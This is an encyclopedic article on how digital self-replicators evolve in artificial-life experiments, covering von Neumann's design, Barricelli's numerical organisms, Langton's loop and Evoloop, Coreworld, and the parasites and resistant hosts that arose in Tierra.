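# Evolution of digital self-replicators in artificial-life experiments

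## How a program copies itself and how copies evolve

A digital self-replicator is a pattern or program in a computer that makes copies of itself. Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in artificial systems, have built such replicators, let them make copying errors, and recorded what evolved. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out the logic of a self-reproducing machine by the late 1940s, before any computer could run one. According to the history *From Idea to Reality*, Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first evolution experiments on an electronic computer in 1953, using numbers that copied themselves along a strip of memory. Replicators that were ordinary computer programs came around 1990. The best known early system is Tierra, by the biologist Thomas Ray. Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown began its successor, Avida, in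 1993. In more recent work, self-copying programs have arisen from random code rather than from a hand-written replicator.

Biologists use these systems because evolution in a computer is fast and leaves a complete record. The experiments also bear on the engineering question of whether the descendants of a replicator built for a purpose will still serve that purpose.

### Programs that copy themselves

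A program is a list of instructions in a computer's memory, where each place has a numbered address. Each instruction is a small operation, such as adding one to a number, copying the contents of one address to another, or jumping to a different point in the list. The processor keeps the address of the next instruction in an instruction pointer. It fetches the instruction at that address, decodes it, carries it out, moves the pointer on by one place and starts again. Instructions are stored in memory as numbers, so a program can read them as data and write them somewhere else, an ability that all digital self-copying depends on.

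The replicators in Tierra and Avida run on a virtual computer, which is a program that imitates the processor and memory of another machine, often one that nobody has built in hardware. Ray (1991) gave three reasons for this in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. Machine code that evolves on a real computer could become a virus that is hard to eradicate, but on a virtual computer it is only data. A virtual computer can also be moved to new hardware when the old hardware becomes obsolete. Finally, almost any random change to a program in an ordinary machine language breaks it, which leaves evolution almost no working variants to select from, but the designer of a virtual computer can choose a more forgiving set of instructions. Ofria and Wilke, in *Avida*, describe a language in which every sequence of instructions will run, though it may do nothing useful.

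Suppose a program of 80 instructions occupies addresses 500 to 579, with a recognisable marker at each end. Its first instructions search the memory for the two markers, store their addresses and use them to calculate the program's length. The program then requests a free block of 80 addresses, say 2000 to 2079, that only it can write to. A loop copies the instruction at 500 to 2000, adds one to both addresses, subtracts one from a counter, and repeats until the counter reaches zero. After 80 rounds the block holds a second copy of the program. A final instruction releases this offspring. The system gives the offspring its own instruction pointer, the parent can no longer write to that block, and both programs run. The parent then reserves another block and begins again.

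Tierra's ancestor, the hand-written replicator that starts an experiment, follows roughly these steps, as Ray traced in *The Tierran Ancestor* (1995). It executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one, because it measures itself only once. Nearly all of these instructions are executed in the copy loop, so copying time varies roughly with the program's length.

The loop copies all 80 instructions, whether they are useful, useless or damaged, and the copy becomes the offspring's genome, the sequence of instructions it will pass on in turn. The designers deliberately make copying unreliable, which introduces errors. Ray generally set the mutation rate at about one altered bit per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly 3 to 8 of every 100 copies of an 80-instruction program contain an error.

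### Von Neumann's description

Von Neumann approached self-reproduction through a puzzle about complexity, which he set out in lectures in 1949. His colleague Arthur Burks edited them after von Neumann's death for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Von Neumann judged a machine's complication by the difficulty of what it can do, not by how intricate its structure is. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A machine that builds another must contain a full description of the product and rules for building it, so complication should fall with each generation. Yet organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over geological time, more complicated ones. He surmised that machines with fewer than a certain number of parts can build only simpler machines, while those above that threshold can build their equals or superiors. He thought the threshold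 was in the millions but admitted that he had no good estimate. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he also saw self-reproduction and evolution as a way to get machines complex enough for real scientific and engineering problems.

His design has three working parts and a coded description. Write φ(X) for the description of a machine X. Part A is a general constructor, which takes any φ(X) and builds X out of loose components, using up the description as it goes. Part B copies descriptions. Part C is the control: it makes B duplicate φ(X), makes A build X from one of the copies, attaches the other copy to X, and cuts the pair loose. Now let X be the machine A + B + C itself. Then

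(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C),

and the machine has reproduced. Burks noted that B has to make one copy more if the parent is to keep a description too.

The scheme depends on using the description in two ways. A translates it into a machine, and B copies it without translating it. Because B copies the description directly, the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, and Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, point out that von Neumann drew the distinction before anyone knew DNA's structure.

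Because von Neumann's machine builds its offspring from a description, it can pass on some random changes without losing the ability to reproduce. Suppose the machine also has a device D, with its own passage in the description. A random change to A, B or C will usually end reproduction. If the passage for D changes instead, the offspring has a modified device D′, inherits the modified description, and reproduces as before. Since A builds whatever a description specifies, a parent needs no new abilities to produce more complicated offspring. Von Neumann thus showed that self-reproducing machines need not produce ever-simpler offspring. He left open whether evolution would lead to more complicated ones, and thought the question needed a clearer definition of "efficiency" before an answer could carry much weight.

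He had also considered a machine that copies another by inspecting it directly. He set the idea aside because a machine's parts connect in all directions, and a copier would have trouble keeping track of the ones it had already recorded. A linear chain is easy to copy. A program in memory is a linear chain from the outset, so the self-copier can dispense with both the constructor and the separate description. Sipper, in *Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication*, makes the related point that the power to construct anything is sufficient for self-replication but not necessary. Under Avida's default rules, according to McMullin and Hasegawa, in *Von Neumann Redux*, 15 instructions are enough for a self-copier. (They also put a von Neumann reproducer into Avida, and self-copiers soon displaced it.)

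The fifteen instructions of an Avida program can't be fairly compared with the millions of parts in von Neumann's machine, because the Avida world supplies much of what that machine had to do for itself. A world's rules can prevent self-replication even when the world can carry out any computation. Cotler and colleagues constructed such a grid world and proved that it cannot sustain non-trivial self-replication, because its computing elements halt whenever they meet one another or enter each other's territory.

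### When copies evolve

A program that always copies itself perfectly produces only identical programs. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in those rates. Programs must therefore copy themselves, vary in ways their copies inherit, and differ in how well they survive and reproduce. The conditions are not specific to genes or cells, and Lewontin applied them to molecules as well as animals. One of his examples was RNA that an enzyme copied in a test tube. A mutant had an advantage over the original RNA only in the presence of an inhibitor, where it doubled in quantity in 2.0 minutes and the original took 4.1. Without the inhibitor, both took 1.0 minute.

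Selection does not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in unlimited broth and one divides faster, their proportions will change. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, observed that several standard formulations miss this case because they measure success by the number of offspring. In his example, every individual of either type splits into two, so both types have the same number of offspring. But if one type splits daily and the other every second day, the first grows by a factor of 2 per day and the second by √2, about 1.41, so success has to be measured as a rate per unit of time.

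A population of programs that doubles every T instructions grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t instructions. Two variants might receive equal processor time (the number of instructions the system lets a program execute) but need 1,000 and 1,100 instructions respectively to make a copy. By the time each lineage has executed 55,000 instructions per program, the faster variant has gone through 55 generations and the slower through 50, so they have multiplied by 2^55 and 2^50. The ratio of faster to slower programs has therefore grown by a factor of 2^5, or 32. If the variants started in equal numbers, the faster one now makes up 97 per cent of the population. If it started as one program in a thousand, it makes up 3 per cent after 50 generations of the slower variant, half after 100, and 97 per cent after 150.

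No memory could hold 2^50 programs, so a real system must delete some to make room for new ones. Deleting both variants at the same rate doesn't change the ratio between them. A self-copier of 80 instructions could gain an advantage of about 10 per cent by losing seven or eight of them.

### Imposed and arising selection

Nobody scored the programs in that example, but most evolutionary software does use scores. A genetic algorithm, as Ofria and Wilke describe it, creates random candidate solutions to a problem, gives each a fitness score, keeps a subset based mainly on the scores, varies them, and repeats the process until one is good enough. The experimenter writes the scoring rule, and the software copies the solutions. Ray argued that such artificial selection could never be as creative as natural selection. He wrote that programs that copy themselves find ways to exploit one another,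 and that these create "implicit fitness functions" that no designer would have thought of.

Programs in Tierra compete for memory and processor time. They share one memory, called the soup, and take turns executing. When the soup is nearly full, the system removes programs, mostly the oldest, though execution errors lead to earlier removal. A program succeeds if it leaves copies before it is removed. Although this selection arises within the system, its direction can depend on how the experimenter sets the length of each turn. Equal turns favour short programs, turns proportional to a program's length remove that advantage, and turns that increase more steeply with length favour long programs.

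Many systems lie between the two kinds. Ray (1996) classified them by how selection works. In one, users pick the images they like. In another, virtual creatures fight for a block under a fixed rule, but the winner depends on the opponent. Avida mixes the two kinds. The experimenter gives programs extra processor time for completing tasks, which are computations separate from copying. A program that completes a task runs faster but must still copy itself.

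Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, began with random 32-byte programs and supplied no copying. Passing an arithmetic test only raises a program's chance of running jointly with another program, from 0.3 to 1 in the basic set-up, and copying happens only if the joint code performs it. They contrast this with Avida, where the reward speeds up a built-in copying instruction, but extra processor time is just as useless to an Avida program that cannot copy itself. The bigger difference is that Avida experiments normally start from a working replicator. In the random soup, the first replicators to spread filled their whole length with copying code, and the number of tasks solved fell even though tasks were rewarded throughout. The number recovered when replicators that needed only a few bytes for copying took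 over.

### Drift and departure from design

Populations also change through genetic drift, which is random change in the frequency of variants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates it with a blindfolded person who draws coloured balls from an urn. Colour doesn't affect which balls are drawn, but a small handful may still have quite different proportions of colours from the urn. For the same reason, drift is stronger in small populations. It can eliminate a superior variant while that variant is still rare. In the Moran process, a standard model in which each newborn replaces a randomly chosen member of a population of fixed size, a single mutant that reproduces 10 per cent faster than the rest has only about a one in eleven chance of taking over. In a population of 375, a single mutant with no advantage has a one in 375 chance.

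Departure from design means heritable change away from what the builder intended, whatever the cause. If a builder gives a replicator a task besides copying, and the code for that task slows reproduction, selection favours descendants that have lost it. If the code has no effect on reproduction, copying errors will eventually damage it, and a damaged version may spread by drift. Idle code is rarely completely neutral in a self-copier, however, because every instruction takes time to copy. Repeated runs help to separate the causes, because they tend to change in the same direction under selection and diverge under drift.

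Three outcomes recur often in the experiments. First, parasites evolve, which are replicators that use another's copying machinery to reproduce. They appeared unexpectedly in the first Tierra experiments. Second, copying becomes faster at the expense of other functions, since code for anything else takes up time and space. Third, replicators evolve ways around limits that the experimenter has set. These limits affect selection as any other feature of the environment does, so a heritable variant that escapes one will leave more copies than its rivals.

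## Replicators in cellular automata, from Barricelli's numbers to Evoloop

The earliest digital replicators were patterns in cellular automata rather than programs. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each in one of a fixed number of states. At every time step, all the cells update together by the same rule, which determines a cell's new state from its current state and those of its near neighbours.

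A row of cells that are either on (#) or off (.) makes a small example. Let the rule be that a cell will be on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. Two adjacent "on" cells then develop like this:

```
step 0    . . . # # . . .
step 1    . . # # # # . .
step 2    . # # . . # # .
```

After two steps the row holds two copies of the pair. Under this rule, any finite pattern eventually yields two separate copies of itself, so the pair is not special. Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, discussed a two-dimensional version in which one "on" cell soon becomes five isolated ones. He denied that the cell had reproduced itself, because the transition rules alone produced the copies. Sayama and Nehaniv's (2024) review, *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, also classes such cases as trivial. In each experiment below, the rule is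 likewise responsible for some of what the replicators seem to achieve, though how much varies.

### Barricelli's numbers

Barricelli, a viral geneticist with a background in physics, ran his experiments on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to Dyson's *Barricelli's Universe*, he started on the night of 3 March 1953 with random numbers he had generated by drawing playing cards from a shuffled deck. He published the results in Italian in 1954, in a journal that closed ten years later. Taylor and Bianchi believe this was the first publication on experiments in computational evolution, and they have translated it into English (*A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli's "Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione"*, 2026). Taylor reports that he also rewrote the simulation in C++ and regenerated the original figures (*Barricelli translation and commentary submitted*,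 2026).

Barricelli doubted that reproduction, mutation and selection were enough to start an evolutionary process like the one that produced living things. In the 1954 paper, now available as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (2026), he argued that at least one more principle was needed and proposed symbiosis, the idea that genes began as independent replicators and came to depend on one another. *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962), his fuller account in English, begins with a rule that involves no symbiosis. A number n stays where it is and also copies itself n squares away in the next row, to the right if n is positive and to the left if it is negative. Collisions produce new numbers. The numbers best suited to this world survive, but they remain single numbers.

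He then changed the rule so that a number could multiply only in company. Under the new rule a number n no longer stays in place. It moves n squares. If the square it moves to held a different number m in the previous row, a second copy of n appears m squares from where n started. (If that square was occupied too, n may gain yet another copy in the same way.) Suppose a row has a 3 in square 0 and a 1 in square 3:

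```
square          0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9
generation 0    3  .  .  1  .  .  .  .  .  .
generation 1    .  3  .  3  1  .  .  .  .  .
generation 2    .  .  3  .  3  1  3  .  .  .
generation 3    .  .  .  3  .  3  1  3  1  3
```

The 3 moves to square 3, where the 1 had been, so a second 3 appears one square to the right of its starting point. The 1 moves to square 4, which was empty, and gains nothing. By generation 3 there are four 3s and two 1s. Alone, either number would have slid along the row for ever without multiplying. (This is a cellular automaton only in a loose sense, since a large number acts on squares a long way off.)

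In the simplest version of the rules, two identical numbers that arrive in the same square merge into one, and two different numbers leave it empty. No new numbers can arise, but the existing ones can form patterns. In one run, 5, 1 and −3 settled within a few generations into a repeating block of eight squares (5, −3, 1, −3, empty, −3, 1, empty) that then filled the row. Barricelli called such a block a symbioorganism.

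To get mutations, Barricelli let some collisions leave a new number behind. Under one of his rules, if the square directly above the collision is empty, the size of the new number is the distance between the nearest numbers to the left and right of that square. The new number is positive if those two have the same sign and negative if their signs differ. Variation therefore came from encounters between patterns, without random numbers. He had tried random mutations in earlier experiments, with comparable results.

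Barricelli's example of a parasite came from a run of 100 generations on a row of 80 squares, which he had filled with 1s, −1s and blanks by tossing two coins. Several symbioorganisms formed. One of them, (1, −2, 1, 1, −2, empty), cannot maintain itself when placed alone in a row, and loses its numbers one by one until none is left. Next to another pattern from the same run, (1, −1), it reproduces normally, and the other pattern gradually disappears. It is a parasite in the same sense as a parasitic program, except that it relies on its host for suitable numbers rather than for code. Parasites were among Barricelli's main practical difficulties, because they often destroyed their hosts and then died out, which ended the run.

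The Princeton runs of 1953, 1954 and 1956 used rows of 512 numbers and continued for more than 5,000 generations. At first they tended to stall in one of two ways. In "organized homogeneity", a single primitive symbioorganism took over the whole row within a few hundred generations. Its repeating pattern produced no collisions that led to new mutations, so nothing further could change. In "disorganized homogeneity", the row became disordered, and new organisms occasionally formed but were promptly destroyed. Barricelli suspected that the last survivor in these cases had been a parasite that starved, but admitted that he did not entirely understand what had happened.

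He overcame both problems by varying the rules from place to place. Different stretches of the row had different mutation rules, several rows ran in parallel with slightly different reproduction rules, and every 200 or 500 generations two rows exchanged a segment of 50 to 100 numbers. He did not fully understand why this worked either, and later found that it would probably fail with any other combination of rules. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) replicated his one-dimensional worlds in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*. They list among his main findings that worlds with a single rule produced symbioorganisms but no open-ended evolution, and that worlds with different rules in different patches stayed active for longer.

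In the 1956 run that Barricelli described in most detail, every number in the original pattern was replaced several times. After generation 1,800 the pattern repeated only every 72 numbers, and evolution then slowed. To test whether the later organisms were better competitors, he put old and new ones in the same row under the rules they had evolved under. The organism from generation 5,000 replaced its relative from generation 1,800 within 27 generations. In another lineage, the variety from generation 4,000 took 35 generations to eliminate the one from generation 2,500. These are single trials, but they are good evidence of selection because the rules give a pattern no advantage for having appeared late.

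Barricelli also imposed selection from outside. Ashford and colleagues describe later experiments in which two symbioorganisms competing for the same place played a board game called TacTix. Their numbers encoded their strategies, and the winner reproduced. The symbioorganisms' play improved over the generations.

### Langton's loop

A symbioorganism is more than a single "on" cell because only certain combinations of numbers persist, but the rule itself moves and duplicates every number. Von Neumann's machine was at the other extreme, with a general constructor designed for a grid whose cells had 29 states. Edgar Codd later designed a machine that needed only eight states, but it was still as complex as a modern digital computer. As far as Langton knew in 1984, nobody had run either machine.

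Christopher Langton, who later founded artificial life as an organised field, asked how simple a self-reproducing pattern could be without becoming trivial. He dropped the requirement that it be able to build any given structure, because no natural organism has been shown to meet it. Instead, he required the pattern both to carry out its stored instructions and to copy them, as von Neumann's machine does. He also required the parent to do most, though not all, of the work of producing its offspring.

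The basic component of his loop, which he took over from Codd, is a path of cells in state 1 between two walls of cells in state 2, called the sheath. A signal is a pair of cells, such as 7 followed by 0, that moves along the path by one cell per step. Here a "7" signal is travelling to the right:

```
2 2 2 2 2 2 2 2
1 1 1 0 7 1 1 1
2 2 2 2 2 2 2 2
```

Langton bent such a path into a square ring of 28 cells, with a short arm leading out at one corner. Six "7" signals and two "4" signals circulate in the ring. Including the sheath, the pattern has 86 non-empty cells.

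Whenever a signal reaches the junction with the arm, it splits in two. One copy continues round the ring, so the parent keeps its instructions, and the other goes down the arm. At the tip, each "7" makes the arm one cell longer, and the two "4"s together make it turn left. Each lap of the signals therefore builds one side and one corner. After four laps, the arm has turned back on itself and fused with its own side, closing a ring that already has instructions circulating inside it. Signals that collide at the new junction produce two new signals, one of which travels back towards the parent, and the offspring then separates.

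Langton's main difficulty was fitting a loop's description inside the loop, because Codd's code needed six cells of instructions to extend a path by a single cell. Making the loop square reduced the requirement to a quarter, since the same instructions build all four sides. That was still not enough, so Langton changed the transition rules so that paths needed fewer signals. In Codd's automaton, for example, a "7" had to be followed by a "6" to extend a path, while in Langton's the "7" is sufficient. The loop is small partly because some of what Codd encoded as instructions is built into Langton's rules, a table of 219 entries.

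The loop cannot evolve. Its rules are deterministic and nothing alters its signals, so all its descendants are identical and selection has no variants to act on. Loops also never die, so no space would become free for a better variant. A loop can't build into space that another loop occupies, so once neighbours surround it, it stops reproducing permanently. The tutorial *Self-replicating automata* compares the result to coral, with a thin living layer around a core of inactive loops.

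Langton was aware of this. In a passage that Sayama and Nehaniv quote, he imagined colonies of loops that carried extra machinery, and he thought variation in the part of the description that coded for it would be enough for natural selection to act on. Sayama and Nehaniv call what his loop does self-replication, and reserve "self-reproduction" for systems whose copies can differ from the parent in heritable ways.

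### Death, collisions and smaller loops

Hiroki Sayama first dealt with the loops' immortality. In 1998 he added a ninth state to Langton's automaton, which could spread through a loop and dissolve it. Loops now died and new ones replaced them within a finite space. They still did not evolve, because the rules covered only the situations that come up in ordinary copying, so a loop modified by a disturbance from another loop could not keep working.

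Evoloop, which Sayama (1998) presented later the same year, has the same nine states but a thoroughly revised rule table. The new rules let copying continue in many irregular local situations. In any situation the table does not define, the dissolving state appears and spreads through all the active cells connected to that spot. In a crowded grid, arms constantly run into other loops, and a collision either destroys what is there or leaves a working loop with a different set of signals. As in Barricelli's rows, mutations come from encounters between replicators and nothing is random, so the same starting pattern always produces the same evolutionary history.

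The signals determine a loop's size, so a collision that changes the signals can change the size. Langton's figures illustrate this, although Evoloop's geometry differs in detail. With six "7"s, the arm grows by six cells and then turns, which makes a side of seven cells and a ring of 4 × 7 = 28. If a growing arm runs into a neighbour and one "7" is lost before the offspring closes, the offspring may not work. If it does, it will build sides of six cells, its ring will measure 24, and it will pass on the shorter set of signals.

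A smaller loop also copies itself faster, so it leaves more offspring in the same time. Signals move one cell per step and have to go round the loop four times, which takes at least 112 steps in a ring of 28 cells and 96 in a ring of 24, or 14 per cent fewer. In general, the four laps take at least 16(k + 1) steps in a loop with k "7"s. A smaller loop also fits into gaps where a larger one would hit a neighbour.

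The same geometry limits how far the loops can shrink, because a ring has to hold its own instructions. Langton spaced his signals three cells apart, so k "7"s and two "4"s occupy 3(k + 2) cells of a ring that has 4(k + 1). The signals fit only if k is at least 2, so selection could not produce a smaller loop under rules of that kind.

Evoloop behaved as this reasoning would predict. In *A new structurally dissolvable self-reproducing loop evolving in a simple cellular automata space*, Sayama (1999) reported that the loops varied although he had provided no mechanism to promote evolution, and that the population moved gradually from a larger hand-built ancestor towards the smallest loops. Evoloop researchers number the species by size. By the end of the run, species 4, the smallest and the fastest to reproduce, was the only one that still could.

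Barricelli's competition tests showed selection in the 1950s, in rows of numbers that Ashford and colleagues count as one-dimensional cellular automata. Sayama and Nehaniv call Evoloop the first artificial life in a cellular automaton to show true Darwinian evolution, which holds only if Barricelli's work is excluded. Evoloop was new in that its evolving patterns built their offspring from inherited instructions.

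### Attempts to get more than small loops

Evoloop is a disappointing model of evolution if it always ends with the same small loop, and researchers tried several ways to get more out of it. Salzberg and Sayama, for example, recorded the full signal sequence of every loop that appeared in their simulations. They found far more variety than anyone had noticed, because loops of the same size can carry their signals in different arrangements, and the number of possible arrangements rises steeply with size. According to Sayama and Nehaniv, the loops also kept evolving long after they had reached the minimum size. Judging Evoloop by size alone therefore misses part of its evolution, although the continued changes affected how loops of a given size were arranged without enabling them to do more.

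Other experiments changed the loops or their environment. Salzberg and colleagues exposed Evoloops to changing, hostile environments. Sayama gave loops ways to protect themselves in collisions, which helped more species survive. In *Sexyloop*, Oros and Nehaniv added a tenth state and rules that let colliding loops transfer genetic material. With a later version, they showed that evolution can maintain this ability and that the ability affects species diversity. The reported gains from self-protection and genetic transfer were in diversity, and neither produced a lineage of loops that kept acquiring new abilities.

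During the 1990s several groups instead designed complexity into their loops by adding programs, some of which could perform any computation. Sayama and Nehaniv consider this extra computing power inessential, since it plays no part in replication and has not served as a basis for the evolution of anything more complex. In 2011 Yinusa and Nehaniv tested mutations on a replicator of von Neumann's type. Some were lethal, some were neutral and heritable, and some led to a more complex lineage. This showed that inherited increases in complexity are possible in a cellular automaton. But Yinusa and Nehaniv wrote the mutations themselves, so the experiment leaves open whether such mutations would ever arise within the automaton.

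Hui-Hsien Chou and James Reggia designed transition rules under which self-replicating loops form from randomly placed cells, without an ancestor. Chou (1996), in *Self-Replicating Structures in a Cellular Automata Space*, says that his thesis was the first to show that self-replicating structures could be created automatically in such a space. He also made loops carry codes for possible solutions to a hard logical problem, and built selection among them into the cell space. With a slightly revised transition table, Evoloops can also appear in a grid that contains no ancestor. Not every rule can be expected to produce replicators this way. The Game of Life produces many moving and oscillating patterns, but *Rethinking Self-Replication* (2025) notes that nobody has shown it to produce self-replicators spontaneously. People had tuned both the Chou-Reggia rules and the Evoloop table for loops,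 so these results are weaker evidence about the origin of replicators than the later experiments with random machine code, whose designers had no particular replicator in mind.

### What selection did and what the rules did

In a deterministic automaton, the rules and the starting pattern determine everything that happens. Selection can still explain the results that occur only because certain variants reproduce faster than their competitors. Other results would occur for any pattern under the same rules.

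The duplication of individual numbers in Barricelli's rows is of the first kind. So is the standstill he called organized homogeneity, since his mutations needed collisions between different numbers, which can't happen in a uniform row. In Evoloop, the rules determine the smallest workable size and tie a loop's speed to its length. They also leave loops little to do except copy themselves. Because a loop's signals only build another loop, shrinking streamlines it without any loss of function.

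Selection accounts for the replacement of larger loops by smaller ones that were present at the same time. The evidence for this is strong but indirect: smaller loops copy faster, and they took over. A bias in the mutations might also have contributed. If collisions destroy signals more often than they add them, loops would tend to shrink even if size didn't affect how fast they copied. Repeating the run from the same start would only produce the same outcome. Distinguishing the two effects would require runs from many different starting patterns, with a count of how often collisions lengthen or shorten a loop, or direct contests between loops of different sizes, like those Barricelli staged.

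The loops in Chou and Reggia's world grew larger, and Barricelli's patterns became longer and more elaborate over thousands of generations, so shrinkage is not a general law of replicators in cellular automata. Programs in Tierra shrank, as Evoloops did, but Ray could reverse the advantage of short programs by changing how he allocated processor time. Selection favours faster copying in all these systems, but whether a smaller replicator copies faster depends on the rules of each world.

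## Parasites and defences in Tierra

Programs that share a computer's memory can easily damage one another, because a program that can copy itself into empty space can also copy itself over a neighbour. Such overwriting helped end self-replication in Coreworld, Tierra's immediate forerunner. Ray prevented it in Tierra with a simple rule limiting where each program could write. Programs could still run one another's code, and much of what evolved in Tierra depended on their ability to do so.

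### Coreworld

Coreworld grew out of Core War, a game in which programs in a shared memory compete to shut one another down. Steen Rasmussen noticed that the most successful programs copied themselves. In *Core-Evolution*, Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989) turned the game into an evolution experiment by making its copying instruction unreliable. The memory was a ring of 3,584 places, each holding one of ten instructions with up to two numbers attached. As many as 220 instruction pointers ran through the ring at once, and no place belonged to any particular program. In many runs, the researchers filled the memory with random instructions and added one self-copier, an eight-instruction program called MICE that a Core War player had written.

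The copies of MICE soon stopped working. At the team's listed settings, a word had a 5 per cent chance of changing each time an instruction copied it, so about a third of the copies of an eight-instruction program would contain an error (1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 0.34). Changing any instruction in MICE stopped it from replicating, as did a stray pointer entering it. Some damaged copies became short loops that repeatedly copied one instruction over whatever was in the way, filling large stretches of memory with identical instructions. At the end of one run, about four-fifths of all memory locations held the same comparison instruction.

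Ofria and Wilke describe Coreworld as collapsing into a nonliving state. *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* attributes this to programs overwriting their neighbours while trying to copy themselves. Rasmussen and colleagues, however, report that in some runs much of the memory was taken over by a mixture of two instructions, one that copies a word and one that starts an additional pointer. The copying instruction mostly copied itself or the other, which kept supplying pointers to execute them both, so the mixture spread and withstood disturbance. But the mixture never made a true copy of itself and had no clear boundary with its surroundings. Coreworld remained active after its self-copiers had gone, but it no longer contained individuals that could pass on a genome.

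### Protected memory and open code

In Tierra, each program has exclusive write access to its own block of memory and to a second block it reserves for its offspring. Other programs can still read and execute the code in both blocks. Ray compared this arrangement to a cell's semi-permeable membrane.

The rule deals directly with the overwriting in Coreworld, but it doesn't fully explain Tierra's success. Copying errors were also at least 50 times rarer at Ray's usual settings than at those listed for Coreworld. Protected programs could still die out from too much mutation. Ray saw this happen to two communities after their genomes grew about tenfold, which multiplied the number of errors in each copy.

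The soup holds about 60,000 instructions. A run begins with one ancestor, and after the system has executed about 400,000 instructions there are about 375 programs. One queue, the "slicer", sets the order in which programs run, and another, the "reaper", sets the order in which they die once the soup is about 80 per cent full. New programs join the reaper queue at the bottom, and the program at the top dies next. A program moves up one place when it executes an instruction that fails, unless the program ahead has made more errors. It moves down one place when it successfully executes either of two difficult instructions. A dead program loses its processor and its protection, but its code stays in the soup until another program overwrites it.

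Tierra's language has 32 instructions, none of which contains a numerical address. To jump to another part of its code, a program uses a template, which is a sequence of marker instructions. There are two markers, written here as 0 and 1, and they do nothing when executed. A jump followed by 0001 sends the pointer to the nearest 1110, the same pattern with the 0s and 1s exchanged. Ray took the idea from molecules, which bind to one another by matching shapes. If the system finds no match within a set distance, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the jump has no effect and counts as an error.

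The search continues past the edge of a program's own block. For a program of 80 instructions, a range of 200 to 400 covers a few neighbours on either side, so a program that calls a piece of code it lacks may find it in another program.

### The first parasite

The ancestor has 48 markers among its 80 instructions. The listing published by Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, shows the following layout, with the instructions numbered from 0:

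```
 0-3    1111   start marker
 4-22          measure the program
23-26   1101   marker of the reproduction loop
27-38          reserve memory, call the copy procedure,
               release the offspring, go back to 27
39             spacer
40-43   1100   marker of the copy procedure
44-74          copy the program, return to the caller
75-78   1110   end marker
79             spacer
```

The ancestor measures itself by searching backwards for 1111 and forwards for 1110. The forward search yields 79, the address just after the end marker. The program adds one to include the final spacer, then subtracts the address of its first instruction, 0, to get a length of 80.

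Suppose one bit flips in instruction 42, changing it from 0 to 1. The copy procedure's marker, 1100, becomes 1110, the same as the end marker. The forward search now stops at the first 1110, in instructions 40 to 43, and yields 44. The program adds one and reserves 45 places, so its offspring receives only instructions 0 to 44. The offspring can measure itself, reserve memory, call a copy procedure and release offspring, but it has no copy procedure of its own.

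Even the mutant parent can't make this short copy without help. It still has all the instructions for copying, but its call needs an 1100, and the mutation has removed the only one it had. Its call can succeed only if a neighbour within range has an intact copy procedure. The same is true of the offspring, which Ray named 45aaa. (The number in such a name is the program's length, and the letters are a serial label.)

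When the parasite 45aaa calls the copy procedure, its instruction pointer moves into a neighbour's code. The registers of the parasite's own processor, the few slots that hold its working numbers, still contain the parasite's address, its length and the location of the block it has reserved. The host's code uses these numbers, so it copies the parasite into that block. An instruction at the end of the procedure then returns the pointer to the parasite's code, and the parasite releases its offspring.

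The host loses no processor time, because its own pointer can run through the same code independently. In Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), Ray compared the parasite to a person reading a newspaper over someone's shoulder. The parasite harms the host by competing for space. The ancestor's copy loop executes ten instructions for every instruction it copies, so a parasite of 45 instructions should need about 460 steps per offspring, compared with 813 for the ancestor.

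*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, reports that Ray had expected to tinker for years before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing. The mutation rates make the early arrival of parasites less surprising. Besides the copying errors, Ray had the system flip a random bit in the soup for every 10,000 instructions it executed. In a soup full of ancestors, copying errors and random flips together should change the crucial bit of instruction 42 in some program about once every three or four million instructions. Ray reports that parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions.

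*Tapes Together Strong* (2026) credits Tierra with demonstrating spontaneous parasitism in a shared memory. "Spontaneous" is fair because nobody wrote the parasite, but Ray had unintentionally made parasitism easy. He let programs execute one another's code and let template searches cross from one program into the next, and his markers for the copy procedure and the end of the program happened to differ by a single bit.

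### Resistant hosts and a parasite that got round them

In runs that Ray left to evolve, programs of 79 instructions often dominated for long periods. New parasites kept appearing but failed to spread. To test whether these hosts were resistant, Ray placed the parasite 45aaa in a fresh soup between two copies of one such host, 79aab. The parasite reproduced a little at first and then quickly disappeared. When he repeated the test with the ancestor as host, the parasite and host persisted together indefinitely.

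Resistance must mean that the parasite's pointer can no longer reach or use the host's copy procedure. Ray did not identify which instructions make 79aab resistant. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a general form of escape in which hosts' markers stopped matching the parasites' calls. A host that changed only its marker would also break its own call, so it has to change both, or change the marker to one that another part of its code already calls.

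Parasites of 51 instructions occasionally invaded populations of the resistant hosts. Ray tested fifteen of them against 79aab. Fourteen failed, and the fifteenth, 51aao, settled into a stable cycle with the host. 51aao descended directly from 45aaa, with seven instructions in place of instruction 39. Bit flips can change an instruction but can't insert new ones, so they can't explain the added instructions, and Ray did not know where the seven came from. He also did not trace how they restored the parasite's access to a copy procedure. Still, his test is good evidence that 51aao could live on a host that 45aaa could not.

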